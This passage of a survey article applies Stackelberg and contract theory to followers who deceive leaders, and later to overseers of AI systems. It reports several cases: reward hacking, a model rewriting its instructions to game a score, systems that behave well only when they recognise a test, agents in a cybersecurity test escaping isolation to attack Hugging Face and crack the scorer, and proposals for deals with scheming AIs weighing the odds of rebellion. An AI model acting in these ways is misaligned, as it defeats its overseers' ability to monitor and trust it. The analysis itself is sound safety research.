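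If OPT is her expected profit when he responds exactly and breaks ties in her favour, she can secure at least

OPT − 2√δ + δ.

The proof uses a similar repair to the seller's discount. Starting from the best ordinary contract, she gives him a share s of the profit that the contract would have left her at each outcome. Under that contract, the action she wants was at least as good for him as any other. If he now chooses another action within δ of his best, his share of the profit from it can be lower by at most δ, so the action would have earned her at most δ/s less under the original contract. She keeps a proportion 1 − s of the profit. Her expected profit is therefore at least

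(1 − s)(OPT − δ/s),

and choosing s = √δ gives the bound, because OPT is at most 1.

For example, a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the follower works, at a cost to him of 0.2, and always fails if he does nothing. If she pays him 0.25 for success, he is indifferent between working and doing nothing, and her expected profit is 0.6. To protect herself against a follower with δ = 0.01, she has to pay 0.2625, which lowers her profit to 0.59. The general repair would give him a tenth of her profit and leave her with 0.54, while the bound guarantees only 0.41. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the bound cannot be improved in general, because in some games with many actions the most profit she can secure is arbitrarily close to it.

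Unlike in general Stackelberg games, the leader's secured payoff changes continuously with δ whatever the inducibility gap is, because she can always make the follower care about her profit by giving him part of it. Large margins still reduce what she can secure, because she has to leave him an expected payoff of at least δ to make doing nothing clearly worse for him. She therefore secures either nothing or at most the total surplus minus δ.

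### Why robust contracts are easier to compute

Computing a nearly optimal robust strategy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games, but Bacchiocchi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the best robust contract. The difficulty in both problems is that every follower action must either be at least δ worse for him than his best action or give the leader at least the profit she wants to secure. In a general game, she may have to try exponentially many combinations of these conditions across the follower's actions.

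In a contract problem, payments only move money from the leader to the follower, so the sum of their payoffs from an action is the same under every contract. If this sum is small, an action that leaves the leader with enough profit must leave the follower with little, so it is enough to check that he finds the action unattractive. If the sum is large, it is enough to check that she earns enough from the action. Once she ranks the actions by this sum, she only needs to find where in the ranking the condition to check changes.

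With n actions, this point has n + 1 possible positions. For each position, the algorithm solves a linear program for every pair of actions that could be the follower's best response and his worst near-optimal one. With 30 actions, this means 27,900 linear programs. In a general game with 30 follower actions, a leader would face more than a billion possible sets of near-optimal actions.

This advantage depends on the kind of error. Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite work by Bernasconi and colleagues on a leader who knows only a set containing the follower's true costs. Finding her best worst-case contract is then hard even to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. Linear contracts, too, suit a particular kind of ignorance. When δ is tiny, the problem is almost the ordinary one, and the best contract for the ordinary problem is generally not linear.

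If the leader knows neither the follower's costs nor how his actions affect outcomes, she can learn a good robust contract by trying different payments. In the model of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, she meets a follower of a randomly chosen type in each round and sees only the outcome. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on her average shortfall shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2(m + 1))),

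where T is the number of rounds and m the number of possible outcomes. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as many rounds with two outcomes, and about 4,000 times as many with five. They show that such a steep dependence on the number of outcomes is unavoidable, so learning from scratch is realistic only when she can distinguish few outcomes or already knows a good deal about the follower.

### Followers who may do anything

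A margin does not protect the principal against a follower who ignores incentives altogether. If he is her only follower, he may do nothing, so no contract guarantees her a positive profit. If she has several followers, she can still keep one follower's erratic behaviour from destroying the others' incentives.

Suppose ten workers can each do their part of a job at a cost of 6, and the leader offers each of them 10 if all ten parts are finished. If one worker never does his part, nobody is paid, and the other nine have no reason to work. Requiring only nine finished parts solves this if exactly one worker is unreliable. But if all ten are reliable, any one of them can save 6 by doing nothing and still collect the 10, as long as the other nine work. If the leader instead pays each worker 10 for finishing his own part, each gains 4 by working, whatever the others do. She pays the same 100 as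 under the team bonus when everyone works, but she has to be able to see who did what.

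## When the follower's own behaviour keeps the leader's model wrong

In the designs described so far, the follower doesn't try to mislead the leader, so she can hope to correct her errors about him by watching what he does. But if he knows that she will use what she sees to set his rule, he can act as if he had other goals and get a rule that suits him better. Her model is then wrong even though it fits everything she observes.

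### Hiding a willingness to work

Suppose the leader in the payment example knows that a, the amount of work the follower would do unpaid, is either 0 or 0.5. She watches him for three days without paying him. For the next ten days she wants one unit of work a day, which is worth more than 1 to her, and he can leave if she pays too little. A follower with a = 0 needs a daily payment of 1, and one with a = 0.5 needs only 0.25.

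If a is 0.5 and he behaves naturally, he works half a unit on each of the first three days. She then pays him 0.25 a day, which leaves him no better off than if he had left. If he does nothing for those three days instead, he loses 0.25 a day, or 0.75 in total, but she concludes that a = 0 and pays him 1 a day for work he would do for 0.25. He gains 7.5 over the ten days. Watching him for ten days instead of three would not stop him, because he would lose only 2.5 by pretending. She would need to watch him for at least 30 days.

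She can also make his pay depend less on what she observes. For example, she could commit in advance to paying 1 a day if he was idle and somewhat less if he worked half a unit.

| Daily pay if he worked half a unit | His net gain from pretending | What he does | Her total payment over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.75 | Pretends | 10 |
| 0.70 | 2.25 | Pretends | 10 |
| 0.925 | 0 | Behaves naturally | 9.25 |
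| 1 | −0.75 | Behaves naturally | 10 |

The closest fit saves her nothing, because he never lets her use it. The best she can do is lower his pay by 0.075 a day, which saves her 0.75 in total, exactly what the pretence would cost him. As long as she wants one unit from either kind of follower, she cannot save more than this by watching him.

The result depends on her keeping her promise. Once he has shown that a = 0.5, she would like to cut his pay to 0.25, and if he expects that, he pretends after all.

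### Imitating another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who knows the possible types of follower and their probabilities, but not which type she faces. The follower can consistently imitate another type. In the paper's main example, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The defender gets 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching him in area 2, and −1 if he succeeds. The poacher gets −1 if he is caught. A successful attack is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2 to a type A poacher, and 1 in either area to a type B poacher. The two types are equally likely.

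Against a known type A, she patrols area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to him, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking area 1, she gets 0.5. Against a known type B, she patrols each area half the time and gets 0. Type A wants her to think he is type B, because she would then split her patrols evenly and attacking area 1 would be worth 1 to him. Her payoff from him would fall to 0. Type B gains nothing by imitating type A.

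The defender can remove this temptation with a menu that assigns patrols to each apparent type and takes imitation into account. She keeps the same patrols, but shifts them very slightly towards area 1 when the poacher looks like type B, so that type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher who imitates type B must then also attack area 2, which is worth −1/3 to him, so he prefers to be honest. Although a leader usually wants ties broken in her favour, the defender gains here by breaking one against herself, which lowers her payoff against type B by only 0.005.

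| Defender's approach | Type A's payoff | Her payoff from A | Her payoff from B | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits patrols to the apparent type, A is honest | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fits patrols to the apparent type, A imitates B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits patrols evenly for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the menu, A must keep up any imitation | 0 | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |
| Uses the menu, A can drop the imitation | 1 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.0025 |

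The last row shows how much the menu depends on the poacher continuing to imitate type B. If he can imitate type B until she has set her patrols and then attack area 1, he gets almost exactly 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work, but they expect that a menu could still give the leader at least as much as the best single strategy for all types.

The defender does not benefit from ignoring her estimate altogether in this example, but in others a leader can benefit a lot. In a second example from the paper, a leader who trusts what she observes plays one action against type A and another against type B. Type B gets 0.2 if he is honest and 0.8 if he imitates type A, so he imitates, and the leader's average payoff is close to zero. If she plays the action meant for type B against everyone, he gains nothing by imitating and she averages 0.5. She could also play the action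 meant for type A up to a quarter of the time when she sees signs of type A. Type B would then get at most 0.8/4 = 0.2 by imitating, which is no more than he gets by being honest.

### How well menus work

A leader can always find a menu under which every type of follower does best by being honest, for example by offering all types the same strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that the best such menu gives her at least as much as the best single strategy. Adding a lottery may give her more. In an example with three equally likely types of poacher, no menu without a lottery earns the defender more than 1/3. If a coin toss decides which area the first type should attack, the other two types gain less by imitating him, and the defender earns 2/3.

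Finding the best menu without lotteries is hard when there are many types. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than the best payoff divided by the number of types. If the leader allows lotteries and requires honesty to be optimal for every type, the problem becomes a linear program, so this version is the most practical with many types.

Imitation did much less harm in the paper's simulations than in its examples. In randomly generated games, a leader who naively trusted an imitating follower usually earned almost as much as she would have from an honest one. Gan and colleagues suggest that harmful and helpful imitations largely cancelled out. The harm grew with the number of types, and it was clearer when some types' interests conflicted with hers more strongly than others'.

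Imitation can even help both sides. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader must commit to cooperating or defecting. An honest follower would defect either way, so the leader defects and each gets −2. If the follower convincingly acts like someone who prefers to cooperate when the leader does, both cooperate and each gets −1.

### Inventing an objective

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a follower who can act as if he had any payoffs he likes, not just those from a fixed list of types. He can get the leader to settle on any combination of her strategy and his action, as long as it gives her at least her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does.

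The follower can steer the leader to the strategy he wants by threatening to respond badly to every other one. If she tries another strategy, he takes the action that is worst for her, so no other strategy gives her more than her maximin payoff. The strategy he wants then looks best to her, provided it gives her at least that much. Otherwise, she could switch to the strategy that guarantees her maximin payoff.

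A suspicious leader might check whether any objective could explain the follower's responses. Some threats would fail this check, because a fixed set of payoffs limits how his best response can change with the probabilities she assigns to her actions. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that he can always find payoffs that produce the outcome he wants when he acts as if they were his own, and that he can compute them in polynomial time. Behaviour that fits an objective perfectly is therefore weak evidence that he has that objective.

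In the inspection game, the follower can pretend that nothing deters him by cheating at every inspection rate the leader tries, until she concludes that inspections are pointless. If inspecting a cheat leaves her even slightly worse off than not inspecting him, she stops. He then gets 1 a round instead of 0, and she gets 0 instead of 0.90. If inspecting made no difference to her, he would have to hope that she stops. Birmpas and colleagues show that he can get arbitrarily close to his best achievable payoff without relying on how she breaks such ties, provided that the leader has a single best action against each of his actions.

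The analysis leaves out what he loses while she is learning. If she tests him at an inspection rate of 0.50, he loses an average of 1.5 a round by cheating. After ten such rounds he has lost 15, so he needs more than 15 rounds without inspections to make a net gain. He also has to know her payoffs to work out which objective to fake.

Birmpas and colleagues leave the question of countermeasures open, and they expect the best menu to be very hard to compute when the follower can pretend to have any payoffs. But the leader does not always need such a menu. If she knows from other sources the most that undetected cheating could be worth to the follower, she can fix an inspection rate just high enough to deter him, as she did with payoff intervals. He cannot manipulate that rate through his behaviour, as he could if she adjusted it in response to what he did.

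### What honest mistakes reveal

A follower who isn't trying to mislead the leader may reveal more about his preferences if he sometimes errs. When he always picks his best action, she learns which action that is but not by how much he prefers it. If he follows quantal response, she can also infer how much worse his other actions are from how often he picks them.

Suppose the leader in the inspection game does not know what cheating is worth to the follower, but knows that λ, his precision, is 5. At an inspection rate of 0.10 he cheats 92.4 per cent of the time. The odds are about 12.2 to 1, and dividing their logarithm by 5 gives an advantage of 0.5 for cheating. At a rate of 0.30 he cheats 7.6 per cent of the time, which gives a disadvantage of 0.5. If g is his gain when undetected and p his loss when caught,

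0.9g − 0.1p = 0.5 and 0.7g − 0.3p = −0.5,

so g = 1 and p = 4. A perfect optimiser would always cheat at the first rate and always comply at the second, which would tell her only that p is between about 2.3 and 9 times g.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works in general. If the leader has m actions and sees the follower's exact choice probabilities, she needs to try only m suitably different strategies to learn everything about his payoffs that affects his choices, however many actions he has. If he instead optimises perfectly, the number of responses she needs to see to find her best strategy grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

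The follower's mistakes also show the leader options that a perfect optimiser would never take. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower always gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another. If the leader assumes he never errs, she picks a strategy that earns her 1.1 when he takes the first action but −99 when he takes the second. A follower with λ = 5 takes the second action about 38 per cent of the time, so her average would be about −37. By watching his mistakes, she can discover the potential loss and switch to a strategy that earns her about 38.

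In practice she sees only individual choices and has to estimate the probabilities from them. The number of choices she needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest one, so she learns more slowly as he becomes more precise. If she always inspected a follower with λ = 5, he would cheat about once in 485 million rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing such strategies with mixtures that produce more varied responses. They test this only on simulated followers, and some of their comparisons use ten million responses per game, far more than most leaders could collect. In a game as small as the inspection game, she could locate a perfect optimiser's switching point to within 0.001 from ten responses, although she would not learn how much he would lose by a mistake.

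### Choosing actions that reveal the most

The leader can learn faster by choosing actions for what they will reveal. Chen and colleagues measure how much an action reveals by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the unknown parameter would noticeably change the probabilities of the follower's choices. In each round, the leader picks the action with the highest Fisher information under her current estimate, observes the follower's response and updates the estimate.

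In the inspection game with λ = 5, the leader learns the most about g from a single response when she inspects at a rate of about 0.19, where the follower is almost equally likely to cheat or comply. Her average payoff is highest at a rate of 0.35, where he nearly always complies. She learns about as much from one response at 0.20 as from 17 at 0.35, but her average payoff is only 0.45 at 0.20, compared with 0.81 at 0.35.

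Chen and colleagues handle this conflict by having her minimise

expected cost − ρ × information,

where the weight ρ falls towards zero as the rounds go on. She experiments early and later does what seems best. They prove that her estimate converges to the truth and, with quadratic costs, that her action converges to the best one. They have no guarantee for a limited number of rounds. In 300 simulated runs of 100 rounds, experimenting brought her closer to the best action early on, but a leader who never experimented caught up later.

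These proofs require the follower to respond according to his true objective. If he consistently acts on a false one, the same method converges to the false parameter, and a more efficient method converges sooner. He can also fake noisy choices by matching the frequencies of another type. Gan and colleagues assume perfect imitation, while Wu and colleagues assume sincere mistakes, so neither result shows what the leader could learn from a follower who deceives imperfectly.

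### Errors that more data will not correct

Suppose that in the first example the follower's unpaid work varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 days, the leader's estimate of a has a standard error of 0.02. The estimate is probably close to 0.5 if the follower behaves naturally and close to 0 if he imitates a follower with a = 0, but it is equally precise in both cases. More observations make her more confident either way, so she cannot tell from the estimate's precision whether he is imitating.

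It is more useful to ask who would gain from the leader's conclusion. In the first example, no follower gains by seeming more willing to work than he is, so she can believe one who works half a unit unpaid. But both kinds of follower want to look idle. If the two kinds are equally likely and every willing follower pretends, the probability that an idle follower is willing is still one half after she observes him. The same problem arises with an AI system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

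Learning can also make the follower vulnerable. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), a leader first rewards an action so that a learning follower overvalues it, then exploits that overestimate. A follower may also misread an honest leader because he has seen too little of her play. Karabag, Smith and colleagues therefore recommend, in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), that the leader use less random strategies, which the follower can infer more quickly.

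To correct an error that the follower maintains, the leader needs evidence that the follower does not control or could fake only at a large loss to himself. In the poaching example, the two types differ only because the prices of wildlife products change, so a defender who learns the current black-market price knows the poacher's type without watching him and can set her patrols accordingly.

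## Overseers who may be wrong about an AI system's goals

In this theory, an overseer of an AI system is the leader and the system is the follower if she announces how she will respond to what the system does. Her rule may consist of rewards during training, permissions the system can gain or lose, monitoring, or an offer of something it wants. She bases this rule on a nominal model of the system's goals. Unlike the defender in the poaching example, she often has little evidence about those goals apart from the system's behaviour.

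### Training rewards and later incentives

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out the correspondence for training: the designer commits to a reward function, and the policy that maximises it is the follower's best response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the designer first fits a reward model to people's judgements of a system's answers. She then trains the system to maximise

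average reward − β × divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). This is quantal response with a precision of 1/β, except that the follower starts from the original probabilities instead of equal ones.

Under the formula, if the reward model scores a bad answer 0.5 too high, full optimisation multiplies the odds of that answer by about 1.6 when β = 1 and by about 148 when β = 0.1. A larger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits what the system can learn from correct scores. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly in ways the designer did not intend. The paper describes this as a follower exploiting a misspecified commitment.

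However, the designer in this game knows the follower's objective exactly, because she wrote it. Her mistake is about whether it measures what she wants. Training also changes the follower, and the resulting system may pursue something other than the reward. An overseer who offers permissions or payments to a system whose goals existed before her rule has to guess those goals, which is the problem incentive theory was built to address.

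### Rewarding a follower who plans ahead

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who adds rewards to a follower's environment. The follower's actions determine the probabilities of his next state, and he plans to collect as much total reward as he can. The leader can place non-negative rewards at certain states, up to a total budget, and she gains when he reaches those states. The main application is a network defender who sets up decoys that an attacker mistakes for valuable targets.

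In one example, the follower can reach a goal worth 3 by one path or a goal worth 2 by another. The leader can place a reward on the second path, and she earns 1 if he collects it. With a budget of 1, she can at best make the two paths equally good, so she earns 1 if he breaks the tie in her favour and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 1.5, she can make him prefer the second path by 0.5 by placing the full amount on it.

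Each of the follower's plans is optimal for a region of reward allocations. The standard design may lie on the edge of such a region, where another plan is equally good for him. Wu, Ma and colleagues instead look for an allocation inside a region that gives the leader her best payoff. The allocation's margin is the total amount by which the follower can misperceive the added rewards before he might change his plan. The leader knows from this margin how large an error she can tolerate, which she cannot learn from minimum-sensitivity design.

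If the allocation is inside the region, ties between the follower's best plans also cannot hurt the leader. Suppose he were indifferent between the plan she prefers and one that visits the rewarded states less often. If she lowered all the added rewards slightly, the plan she prefers would lose more value and he would abandon it, so the allocation must have been on the region's edge. He may still have several best plans, for instance because two routes lead past the same reward, but they all give her the same payoff. Such an allocation exists exactly when, with ties broken in her favour, she could reach her best payoff without spending the whole budget.

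This argument assumes the leader cares only about the states she can reward. In another example, two paths lead to the same rewarded state, but only one passes through a state that matters to her. No reward at the end can make the follower prefer that path. An overseer who rewards an AI system only for finishing tasks has the same problem if she also cares how it finishes them. Wu, Ma and colleagues define a stronger margin for such cases that covers errors in all the follower's rewards, but they leave open exactly when the leader can achieve it.

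For a boundedly rational follower, they add a bonus for randomness, with weight τ, to his objective. If he has n actions in each state, the leader still gets at least

best payoff × (1 − 2τ ln n / (b(1 − γ))).

Here b is what he loses by following the best deterministic plan that is not optimal, and γ is the weight he puts on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With τ = 0.01, four actions and b = 0.5, this guarantees about 45 per cent of her best payoff if γ = 0.9, but nothing if γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weakest for a follower who plans far ahead.

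### Computing and testing the robust rewards

To compute her design, the leader first finds her highest possible payoff, assuming the follower breaks ties in her favour, and then maximises the margin while keeping that payoff. The follower's expected reward is linear in how often he takes each action in each state, so a linear program describes his best plan. In an optimal plan, every action is either unused or as good as the best alternative. Integer variables represent these either-or conditions, making the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Because the region is convex, she can check a margin just by raising and lowering the reward at each site separately by that amount.

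Wu, Ma and colleagues used simulated followers to test the design on two grids and a model of a network attack. The table shows the probability-based payoff the leader expects from a follower who optimises perfectly, then what she gets when the follower breaks ties against her or is fairly noisy.

| Test | Expected payoff | Standard design, bad ties | Robust design, bad ties | Standard design, τ = 0.1 | Robust design, τ = 0.1 | Best possible, τ = 0.1 |
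|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | about 0.40 | 0.433 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.194 |
| Network attack | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.407 | 0.583 | 0.620 |

The robust design helped most in the network attack, where its margin was 1.333, compared with 0.087 and 0.061 on the grids. At τ = 0.01, the design came within about 0.006 of the expected payoff in all three tests. But on the larger grid with τ = 0.1, it earned almost nothing, while a leader who knew τ could have earned 0.194, so a leader with a margin computed for a rational follower still needs to model a very noisy one.

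In the network attack, the robust design also allocated more reward than the standard one, using the full budget of 4 units rather than 1.218. The leader's payoff does not include the reward allocated. Decoys may take few resources to set up, but an overseer who offers an AI system real resources would have to count them. The defender also relies on the attacker not recognising the decoys. Computing the design on a laptop took 10 to 20 steps of between 0.2 and 354 seconds each, so it is practical for small models, but a general-purpose AI system has far too many possible states and actions to list.

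### Contracts for agents that misjudge the world

An AI system may also have the goals its overseer expects but a wrong model of its environment. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the true probabilities and pays the agent according to the outcome. She minimises her true expected payment while making the desired action look best under the agent's model.

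For example, suppose work costs the agent 0.2 and succeeds half the time. If the agent knows this, the principal has to pay 0.4 for success, or 0.2 on average. Now suppose work also produces a special result one time in ten, but the agent thinks it does so four times in ten. Neither outcome occurs without work. The principal can then pay 0.5 for the special result alone. The agent values this offer at 0.2, but the principal pays only 0.05 on average. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 small random environments. When the principal and agent held different beliefs, the principal promised more but paid less.

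This saving depends on the principal knowing the agent's error and the agent not correcting it. If the agent in the example has the right probabilities, the promise of 0.5 is worth only 0.05 to it, so the agent chooses not to work. Yılmaz and colleagues therefore have the principal learn the agent's model. She starts with a finite list of candidate models. Each round, she draws one according to her current beliefs, designs a contract for it, and updates her beliefs from the agent's choices. She still has to know the agent's costs, and she can identify its model only if it is on the list.

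In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principal learns what share of the reward to give an agent that delegates mathematics problems to a smaller or larger language model. After trying 21 shares over 3,000 episodes, the principal settled close to the share that theory predicts. The agent had already learned to respond optimally and did not change during the test, so the result is evidence that the principal can learn a contract for such an agent, but not that AI agents generally respond this way.

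A follower that is still learning, like the one in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, may respond to past rules as well as the current one, so a changed incentive may affect it only gradually. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) measures how far a learned follower falls short of its best response but does not guarantee the leader's resulting payoff. Such a guarantee would need a separate argument, because even a tiny shortfall by the follower can greatly reduce the leader's payoff, as in the inspection game.

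### How language models respond to stated payoffs

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models follow the incentives in a contract. The model can keep a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to discover a hazard that threatens its partner. If it reveals the hazard, the team succeeds and the model receives a share α of the benefit. With the partner's behaviour fixed, checking for the hazard pays only if

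α > 0.35 + k.

Each model made 3,015 decisions with different shares and nine costs. Three models began to check more than half the time at a share close to the predicted one, with an average error of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The next table shows how often they checked near the predicted threshold.

| Model | Checking loses 0.05 | Model is indifferent | Checking gains 0.05 |
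|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

If a leader left these three models exactly indifferent, they would check at very different rates, but a margin of 0.05 in favour of checking made all three check almost every time. Ordinary quantal response would predict that an indifferent model checks 50 per cent of the time, which fits none of them.

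A payoff margin against checking worked less well than one in favour of it. When checking lowered their own payoff, Anthropic's Fable 5 still checked in 97.9 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their written explanations, the models sometimes mentioned the loss and put the partner's safety first. This was harmless here, but an overseer who used the stated payoffs to discourage an action would have badly mispredicted Fable 5.

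She also could not conclude that Fable 5 ignores costs. In the full version of the game, where the partner's behaviour was not fixed, it checked in 55.6 per cent of episodes when checking was free and in only 5.6 per cent when it cost 0.15. An estimate from one setting would have been wrong in the other.

Malenfant also let models revise their own instructions to earn a higher score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team success from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but its checking, which was supposed to produce that success, fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The hidden hazard was always the option with the highest stated value, and under its revised instructions the model used that pattern instead of checking. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

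### Ties, precision and effort

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, provides more evidence about ties. He gave six models one-shot games in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. When the payoffs gave the first player no reason to prefer either action, the models that reasoned before answering almost always took whichever action the prompt listed first. One did so in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster varied the order, these models' choices split almost evenly between the two actions and could have looked random.

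Without a random number generator, none of the models tested reliably chose actions with the prescribed probabilities. An overseer who delegates monitoring to a language model and wants it to inspect an unpredictable fifth of cases should therefore have a separate program select them.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted quantal-response models to the choices of four open-weight systems across 144 two-player games. Three systems' choices depended on payoff differences about twice as strongly as people's did. Two versions of one model chose almost identically, but an internal signal of the payoff difference helped to predict choices only in the version with further training. Systems with the same fitted precision (λ) may therefore work differently, and may choose differently when the situation changes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic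 Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) similarly treats λ as a summary of how sharply a model's choices respond to an assumed payoff, not as a measure of its rationality.

The models in Foster's experiment received no money, so his results, like Malenfant's, show how models respond to payoffs described in a prompt. They may respond differently to something they would otherwise pursue. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested incentives in ordinary assistant tasks. Across 240 runs with two models, adding incentive language to the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

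Su treats resource allocation as an incentive if the agent's policy takes it into account. But more computation can help a system succeed whatever its goals are, so this improvement does not show that the system responded to a reward. Finding no detectable effect in 240 runs also does not rule out a small one. Su's results may differ from Malenfant's because Malenfant's models had to compare payoffs to do their task, while Su's models were probably already trying to complete theirs.

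### Tests that the system may recognise

An overseer can also encourage an AI system to behave well by keeping it unsure whether it is being monitored. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers hiding from the system whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system that always recognised tests could behave well only during them. If it cannot tell, it may sometimes misbehave in one and reveal that it is misaligned.

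How well this works depends on how often the system can recognise a test. With the cheating payoffs of the inspection game, making 20 per cent of tasks tests is just enough to deter a system that cannot tell them apart from real tasks. If the system recognises half the tests, it behaves well on those, and the overseer has to make a third of all tasks tests. If it recognises nine in ten, she has to make 71 per cent of them tests. If it recognises every test, no number is enough. She also cannot estimate this ability from good behaviour on tests alone, because a system that recognises tests would behave well on them too.

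In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what they did. The test asked agents to exploit software vulnerabilities and submit a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

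According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that let them calculate the flag for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

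So the agents responded to a scoring rule they had imagined. Under the actual rule, they could have submitted the calculated flags and would probably have had less reason to investigate the scorer. Even an overseer who knew exactly how much they valued a passing score would have mispredicted their behavior if she had assumed they knew her rule.

The overseer would also have needed to know that some tasks were impossible. Suppose a pass is worth 1, an honest failure is worth 0, and failed attempts to cheat carry no penalty. If cheating succeeds one time in ten, an attempt is worth 0.1 on average, which is more than an honest failure. The overseer could remove this advantage by giving at least 0.1 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, or by penalising detected cheating. Either remedy requires her to recognise that agents can gain by cheating on impossible tasks, but not to have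 an exact model of their goals.

The agents behaved differently from one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, rather than simply maximising their own scores. The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on LessWrong reports that one agent refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious. An incentive based on one representative agent would not account for these differences.

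This evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR analysed much of the material with AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data omitted some relevant activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations that look for the causes in training. Knowing what the agents tried to achieve during the incident does not establish which goals they would pursue in another setting.

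### Offers to systems with other goals

Some researchers propose offering misaligned AI systems something they want in return for cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that this could work with early systems that have little chance of taking power, have some trust in the people making the offer, and have goals that people can satisfy with few resources. The overseer would only need to make an offer that the system prefers to its alternatives, which would not require a complete model of the system's goals.

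How large the offer must be depends on those alternatives. Suppose a system estimates a probability p of gaining all available resources by rebelling and gets nothing if it fails. The overseer offers it a share w, and it believes with probability q that she will pay. If its value for resources is linear, it accepts when

qw > p.

If the AI system values resources in proportion to their square root, it accepts when w > (p/q)². The table gives the smallest share that leaves it indifferent.

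| Chance of successful rebellion | Probability of payment | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

If rebellion has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the overseer can misjudge the AI's trust or preferences considerably and still afford to offer it enough, with a generous margin. At 50 per cent, she may be unable to afford any margin. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that in that case people would have to offer a system with linear preferences more than half the universe, and that it might not believe them. Such payments could also help it seize the rest.

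Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a scheme to make offers more believable, in which AI systems cooperate for a fixed term and people pay them later, after verifying that they complied. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that companies adopt rules that would let a system trust an honest offer. Making offers credible may conflict with hidden testing, because a system that often encounters invented situations has reason to suspect that an offer is invented too. An overseer who wants to use both methods needs to mark her real offers with a signal she never uses in tests.

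Negotiating can expose a system as misaligned. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests telling aligned systems to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that willingness to bargain reveals less about a system's goals. But this makes it harder to buy useful admissions. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a system may be unable to prove it is misaligned, and recommends paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. If an admission alone earns a large payment, an aligned system may pretend to be misaligned.

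According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal with an AI system would involve and whether it is worth considering. Part of the disagreement depends on how much harm a refusal would do. If the offer adds to other safeguards, a refusal may do little harm, but a company that relaxed those safeguards because it wrongly expected the system to accept could be much worse off.

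### Whether the guarantees apply

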